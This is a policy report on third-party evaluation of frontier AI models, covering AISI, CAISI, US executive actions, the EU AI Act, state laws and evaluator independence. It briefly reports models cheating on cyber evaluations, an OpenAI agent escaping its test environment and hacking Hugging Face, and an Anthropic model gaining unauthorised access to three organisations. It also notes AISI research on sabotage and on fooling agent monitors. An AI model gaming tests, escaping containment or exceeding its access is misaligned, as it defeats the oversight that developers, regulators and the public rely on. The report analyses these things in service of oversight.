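*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines how companies respond to findings like AISI's. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

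The team narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be credible safety hazards under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

To count as a response, an action had to be specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The team found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

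Governments did not do much either. The team found some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, not the share that companies ignored. A developer that fixed a flaw quietly would count as not responding, and so would one that announced the fix but credited its own staff. Some companies may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers, and an evaluator may report a problem privately in time for the developer to fix it before anything is published. This suggests that companies act on more than the 14% of findings with a documented response. But a company can also announce a fix that doesn't work, and public records alone often won't reveal that. The study can't establish the true rate, and Belfer Center researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

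Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on outside evaluation to hold companies to account. A developer that has fixed a flaw could often say so in a sentence or two in its next system card. Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Requiring developers to answer each serious finding in writing would be a modest start. They could leave out details useful to attackers and still say whether they had changed anything, and the evaluator could then test the fix.

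## What national institutes test and on what authority

Most national institutes can learn things about a model that other outsiders can't, but they have to rely on others to act on what they find. AISI, for example, could publish its findings on GPT-6 Astra but couldn't make OpenAI change the model.

### What governments add and what they lack

Even good chemists hired by a company to check whether its model helps with chemical weapons may not know which steps real terrorist groups have failed at, or what a hostile state is trying to build. An intelligence agency might know both. The other benefits of state testing that the AI Security Institute lists, such as checking companies' claims and improving the science, could come from any good outside evaluator.

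Institutes can also call on staff from other agencies. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government can join CAISI's tests and give feedback through a taskforce called TRAINS. The newsletter item *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's members. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre after AI agents in an AISI test acted against real people.

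Public funding makes an institute independent of developers but not of politics. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISI's official tasks. An agency with that task has a reason to speak more freely about Chinese models than about American ones, even if its tests are sound.

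The institutes mostly lack legal power. AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and nothing in its list of tasks lets it block a release.

Testing models is no easier for a government institute. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model. Its testers reword prompts, retrain models on relevant tasks, give them software tools and break their safeguards, but may still miss some of what a model can do. They also found that a model's skill varied greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one kind is weak evidence about the others. Defining in advance which results would cross a dangerous threshold was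 still a long-term aim for the institute.

### AISI and CAISI compared

AISI is a directorate of Britain's science department. CAISI recently changed its name again and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although NIST's website still uses both names. The change was probably a response to President Trump's reported order in September 2026 that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

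| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | Neither appears in NIST's description |
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | The same four and xAI |
| Work so far | More than 30 frontier models | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Risks | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse, loss of control, weak safeguards, effects on people | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and security flaws or hidden behaviour in foreign models |
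| Recent publications on models | Tests of named American and Chinese models | Tests of Chinese models |
| Power to compel access or block release | None | None |

Much of the information on AISI comes from its own list of publications and from an article Marta Granados Hernández wrote for CEPA, a think tank. The staff figures are too old and incomplete to show which institute is bigger. Counts of work aren't comparable either, because one model can go through several evaluations.

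CAISI and AISI differ more clearly in scope. CAISI's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks", mostly to national security. AISI covers those and also studies how AI persuades people, whether models would sabotage safety research, and whether the systems companies use to monitor their AI agents can be fooled.

Both institutes can get deeper access to models than the public has. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. AISI has used early access, which developers grant voluntarily, to get models changed before release. For example, Granados Hernández reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all were fixed before launch. "Would have let users develop" is probably too strong, since getting an answer past a filter is only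 one of the obstacles to making a weapon.

Bodies elsewhere have different jobs. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, but it belongs to the same international network as the institutes. Japan's government leads a G7 project on AI safety. Singapore's institute has worked on how to test a whole product, including its tools and data, rather than the model alone. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test should inform, and to use light tests to find out whether a deeper one is worthwhile, which could save a small institute months of unnecessary testing.

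### The American changes of 2026

On 5 May, NIST announced CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

Four weeks later the president gave the most sensitive cyber testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and signed on 2 June, doesn't mention CAISI at all. The director of NIST is only one of several officials whom the lead agencies have to consult. The order sets up the following process:

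1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
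3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

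A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reported pause and urged them to let CAISI publish its research, according to a statement from his office (2026).

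CAISI's later output is consistent with the report but doesn't prove it. The model assessments on NIST's list of CAISI publications since June all cover Chinese models: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. CAISI has also kept publishing guidance, including a draft on measuring uplift. But its earlier reports on DeepSeek also covered a Chinese developer, so the public was already learning little from CAISI about unreleased American models.

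The Trump administration was influencing releases without a licensing law. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the government's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve companies' releases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the administration had also used export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

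Agencies had until the start of August to produce a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, and a White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not publish it, according to Forlini (2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

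The Cato Institute accepts that some details should stay secret because they could help attackers, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. This distinction is fair, because when a model never appears among the covered ones, an outsider can't tell whether it scored below the threshold or its developer never submitted it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as additional assessors without making the tests public. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would be less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.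 Still, a second group of experts could catch technical errors that the NSA had missed.

### The request to test in the United States first

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

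The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

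The first reason makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since whoever has it first can repair their systems first. The claim about existing policy is harder to assess. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April, within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although American agencies may have tested that model earlier. The June order puts the government ahead of "other trusted partners", but it doesn't mention allied governments.

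Both companies seem to have complied with the request. Kelly reports that AISI would not get access to the new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice in a month to submit a model. The earlier refusal could reflect the same American policy or a separate choice by Anthropic. Neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation before publication. AISI could still query the models as any customer would once they were on sale, but it stood to lose testing time before release and special access, such as to versions without safeguards.

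On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, so American developers could again give AISI early access. That is still the reported position, but it only permits them to give access. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), doesn't say that either company had resumed sharing, and neither company nor the White House had commented when it appeared.

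### Joint tests and why results differ

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year their institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both countries also belong to a wider network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its other eight members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

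The network's joint exercises mainly aim to improve the tests. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* notes that the second looked at testing language models in different languages. In the third, which Britain, Singapore and Japan led, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) gives the aim as better, shared ways of testing.

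Two competent institutes can get different results from the same model because they set up or score the test differently. The network's first best-practice guide, completed in July 2026, covers both problems, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). One important setting is the limit on how much computing power an agent may use. AISI found that raising this limit changed a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving.

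The clearest detailed example is a cyber test of Kimi K3 that AISI and CAISI ran together in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main parts. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome, into working attacks. In the second, it had to complete a 32-step break-in of a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

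| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that led to full control | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Overall score on browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher than Kimi K3 |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 got through the whole network in one of ten attempts, and on average it got more than halfway. From the same results, one institute could truthfully report the average and another the 90% failure rate.

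Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model's true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, an institute that runs ten attempts has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. If two institutes each run ten, there is about a 45% chance that only one of them sees a success, even if their methods are identical.

Cheating by models could add to the differences between institutes' results. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An institute that reads through a model's work might reject a success that another institute's automatic scoring would count.

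AISI and CAISI produced a single joint assessment of Kimi K3, so the test can't show how often institutes disagree. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, so the model's overall cyber score came from the browser test alone. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Publishing the settings and scoring rules would help explain many disagreements between test results. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards. That much openness should usually let another institute see why its result differed, even if it can't repeat the whole test.

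### The weakness of access by agreement

Voluntary access let institutes start testing without waiting for a new law, and a cooperative developer can turn off safeguards, explain odd results and fix problems before release. Even the Kimi K3 test benefited from this cooperation. The testers measured the American models with some safeguards off, which made the comparison more informative.

A developer can stop cooperating just when its model is most worrying. The September dispute showed that a foreign government could also interrupt access for Britain's AISI with a request. AISI had published a joint test with CAISI only two months earlier, so close working relations gave it little protection.

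CAISI has no more formal power than AISI, but it belongs to a government that can use export controls and put heavy pressure on American companies. A developer might find it much harder to refuse an American request than a British one. Political pressure is still a poor substitute for a legal duty, because a law could specify which models a company must submit and let the company challenge a demand. A private request from the White House can change within weeks, as this one did.

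An institute that needs goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. AISI doesn't seem to have hesitated in September, when it published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra within days of the news about the White House request. But this is only one case, and outsiders wouldn't normally know if an institute had softened or dropped a report.

AISI has not responded by asking for legal powers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day after the Telegraph reported the American reversal, warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. AISI wants to work with developers on good practice that could later contribute to formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

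This approach may keep developers willing to talk, but it depends more on their goodwill. If AISI loses early access to a finished model, it can still test the public version after release, but it has no public version to test if a developer won't let it examine a model during training.

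## What regulators can require

AISI has to ask developers for access, but a regulator can, if the law allows, penalise a company that refuses. "Mandatory testing" could mean any of four powers, and a law can grant one without the others. A regulator might make a developer test its own model, make it bring in outside testers, test the model directly, or act on the results, for example by keeping a dangerous model off the market.

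The four laws that matter most for frontier developers in late 2026 are the EU's AI Act and three American state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is already in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, both take effect in January 2027, but SB 315's main duties start a year later.

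| Law | Make the developer test | Require outside testing | Test the model directly | Act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not in the Act itself; a voluntary code requires it of signatories, with exemptions | Yes, with its own staff or appointed experts | Yes: safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | Indirectly: the company must follow its own published framework | No, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | No | No |
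| New York RAISE Act | Indirectly, as in California | No, but the same disclosure | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Indirectly, as in California | No, but an outside audit every year from 2028 | No | No |

The states can fine a company for breaking their rules, but none of the three laws lets officials block a model because it did badly on a test. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can block a model for that reason.

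### The EU's duties and powers

The AI Act's heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not require outsiders to do the testing, and the Act's preamble mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives.

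Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of that panel, but they must be independent of AI developers. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

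If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to require safeguards. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A recall would have little effect on a model with public weights, because people could keep their copies.

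The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office will therefore probably need outsiders such as METR, which already assists it, to do much of any testing.

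### The Code of Practice on external evaluators

The EU's main rules on outside testing are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, while other companies must satisfy the Commission that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

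Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. An evaluator is "adequately qualified" under the Code if it meets three conditions:

- It has significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- It has suitable information security.
- It has agreed to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see.

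The Code doesn't create a list of approved evaluators, so the developer is the first to judge whether a candidate meets these conditions.

One of two exemptions lets a developer skip the outside test for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through a full assessment. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, and there must be no known difference likely to increase the risk. This spares companies from repeating expensive tests after every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, relying partly on quick tests that could miss a change an outside evaluator would find.

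The other exemption is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed other parts of the Act. Most rules on high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That delay doesn't change the duties on frontier models.

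The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

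In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly mentioned the Commission's strongest power. Asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, he said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had written to both companies about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both developers had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. It isn't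 clear whether these requests date from August or later.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One argument against applying it is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a test. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the Act still applies. A narrow reading would affect more than these two companies, because it would leave the AI Office with little authority over models that only a developer's staff can use.

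All the steps reported so far are requests for information. None is an evaluation by the Commission, a fine, or an order to restrict a model. Four months is too short a time to conclude that the Commission won't go further, because the Act's procedure usually starts with requests.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. All three laws focus on catastrophic risk, the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack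 or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework; a summary of risk assessments with each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary |
| What it reports to the state | Risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, but incidents within 72 hours |
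| What an outsider must audit | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance with the rules on frameworks and disclosure, every year |
| Auditor's required qualities | None | None | Competence, access to frontier safety expertise, no financial interest |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

None of these laws lists the tests a company must run. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it uses third parties, and the state can fine it for failing to comply with the framework. This makes a voluntary promise to use outside evaluators enforceable, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise very little. A company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

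Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required a third-party audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

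Illinois adopted an audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. Each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents.

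An Illinois auditor could check whether a developer ran the biology tests it promised in its framework. But the auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether those tests were good, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with a few suitable contractors might therefore qualify. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. No state official approves the auditor in advance. California has a separate new scheme for designating evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use them.

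Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document that imposed equivalent requirements, including independent audits. The voluntary federal testing process from June 2026 doesn't appear to qualify, because it doesn't require an independent audit.

The fines in all three states are small for large developers. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. By contrast, the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, or 3%. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not test results.

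### When a developer can't find an evaluator

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in March 2028 that is much better at biology than its last one. The developer runs its own tests, but every outside evaluator with the right expertise is busy until the summer.

If the developer has signed the EU's Code, it can't use the "similarly safe" exemption, because the model is more capable in the area of concern. The developer may still be able to release the model under the exemption for failed searches, but a search that began in February would probably not count as early. A public call would take four weeks, and AISI's experience suggests that demanding tests can take several more, so the developer should have started in 2027. Even after a proper search, it would need to leave a larger margin for error, because a result just below a dangerous threshold might be acceptable only with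 outside confirmation.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code can't rely on its exemption. The AI Act doesn't expressly require an outside test, but the developer would have to show that its own approach was adequate. The Commission could appoint experts to evaluate the model if the legal conditions were met, though it might have trouble finding them for the same reason as the developer.

In California and New York, the developer could release the model and state truthfully that no outside evaluator had taken part. It would break the law only if its framework had promised an outside test. In that case, the developer would probably amend the framework before the release and cite the shortage as the reason.

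Illinois would treat the release in much the same way, because its audit is annual and isn't a condition of releasing a model. But failing to have the audit done is itself a violation, and the Illinois General Assembly made no exception for a shortage of auditors. A developer that couldn't find a qualified auditor for the year would therefore be in breach, however hard it had looked, though the attorney general could decide not to sue and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

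The Illinois rule and the exemption in the EU's Code give companies opposite incentives. In Illinois, hiring a barely qualified auditor is safer for a company than hiring none, so a shortage of auditors could lead to poor audits. Under the Code, a company that wants to avoid outside testing has a reason to search half-heartedly for evaluators, or to decide that the available ones aren't qualified. The Code's approach seems better while evaluators are scarce, because it avoids false reassurance, but it works only if the AI Office checks how companies searched.

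### Whether the requirements have come too early

Some supporters of independent evaluation worry that the law is developing faster than the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that "momentum is outpacing design". It says the bodies that would set standards, accredit evaluators and settle disputes are still at an early stage, and argues that mandates without sound institutions could let the industry capture oversight.

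A shortage of evaluators is a smaller problem for Illinois than for the EU. Illinois needs one audit a year of each large developer, and few companies meet both the revenue and the computing thresholds. Stein and colleagues' worksheet gives experts' estimates of the work a quality-management review takes. Even if each audit took five times the highest estimate, auditing ten companies would occupy only about 25 people full-time.

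The EU's Code calls for outside tests of new models, and these can be far more demanding. By the same experts' highest estimates, running the most intensive kinds of test on ten models a year would occupy hundreds of people, many with rare skills. Not every model would need all of those tests, but a shortage of testers is much more likely for this work.

Hiring more people won't fix poor methods. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two aren't yet feasible. A law requiring them today would either stop development or, more likely, produce certificates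 that meant less than they appeared to.

Supporters of mandates can reply that governments could phase them in. Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that this gives developers time to build compliance programmes. Evaluators may benefit from the delay even more, because a guaranteed market in 2028 gives them a reason to hire and train people now. Without a requirement to buy audits, few firms will prepare to offer them, so the shortage could continue indefinitely.

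This is a good answer to the shortage of people, but a date in a statute won't make the tests more accurate. It would make more sense to phase in what the duty requires as well. Governments could begin with audits of whether companies keep their promises, then require outside model tests for the risks where good methods exist, and require higher levels of assurance only once auditors can provide them. The Code's exemption for companies that look for an outside evaluator and fail to find one already works a little like this, because it becomes harder to claim as more evaluators become available. To stop companies from abusing it, the AI Office could use its information requests to ask which evaluators applied and why the company turned them down.

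## What makes an evaluator independent

From 2028, Illinois will forbid a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but will still let the developer choose and pay the auditor. Whether such an auditor is independent depends on the definition. Splitting independence into five parts helps, because an evaluator can have some without the others.

| Part | What to ask |
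|---|---|
| No ownership | Does the evaluator, or anyone on its team, own part of the developer or a rival? Does either company own part of the evaluator? |
| No dependence | What would the evaluator lose if this client left, or if the result were bad? |
| Choice of questions and methods | Can the evaluator test what it thinks matters, in the way it thinks best? |
| Freedom to publish | Can the evaluator report an unwelcome result without the developer's permission? |
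| Social and intellectual distance | Do the evaluators share friends, career plans and assumptions with the people they check? |

Ownership and income are the easiest parts of independence to write into a contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) starts with these, stating that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

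The choice of questions gets less attention, but an auditor that can't make that choice may achieve little, even if it is otherwise very independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and an auditor with no ties to anyone would have faced the same limit. Freedom to publish is a separate issue. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have restricted METR however it was funded.

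An evaluator that needs early access to models has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, even if it never takes a fee from them. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" for the group but not an existential threat. An organisation that mostly runs pre-release tests would find it much harder to give up those relationships.

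### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. In December 2025 the forum published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1), a standard and checklist by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues for outside evaluations.

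Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. People who directly own shares in the developer, or whose immediate family members do, should take no part in evaluating it. Stosz and colleagues were also concerned about evaluators' working conditions, because developers had withheld information from them and given them very little time.

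The AI Evaluator Forum set out further conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), after several AI companies had called for evaluators to work inside them. Under these conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant business with it. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on its findings. A developer could still pay a flat fee and decide the next year whether to hire the same evaluator again, and that decision might depend on the findings.

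In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the forum, points out other gaps. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

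He gives three examples:

- One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention his former job.
- A former OpenAI consultant, whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

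The examples show that the checklist omits questions it should include. They don't show that anyone softened a finding, so Bak-Coleman goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured". He learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR did report a conflict the checklist would have missed. The forum could fix much of the problem by adding a question about the past few years and another about job negotiations.

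AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor that would benefit from a harsh report. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

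American heart associations let an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug discuss a treatment guideline, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could similarly let staff with ties to a rival of the developer being tested explain a technical point while others write the conclusions.

### Shared networks and views

Evaluators and developers' staff often come from the same small community. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the forum's members as sharing board members, funders and former AI company staff. Much of the members' money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to determine how to do the most good and has long funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for these ties.

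The Center for Democracy and Technology, which Bak-Coleman names as an exception among the forum's members, has raised a similar concern. Its researchers describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier companies' employees, who often have "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. They worry about a monoculture in which nobody questions shared beliefs.

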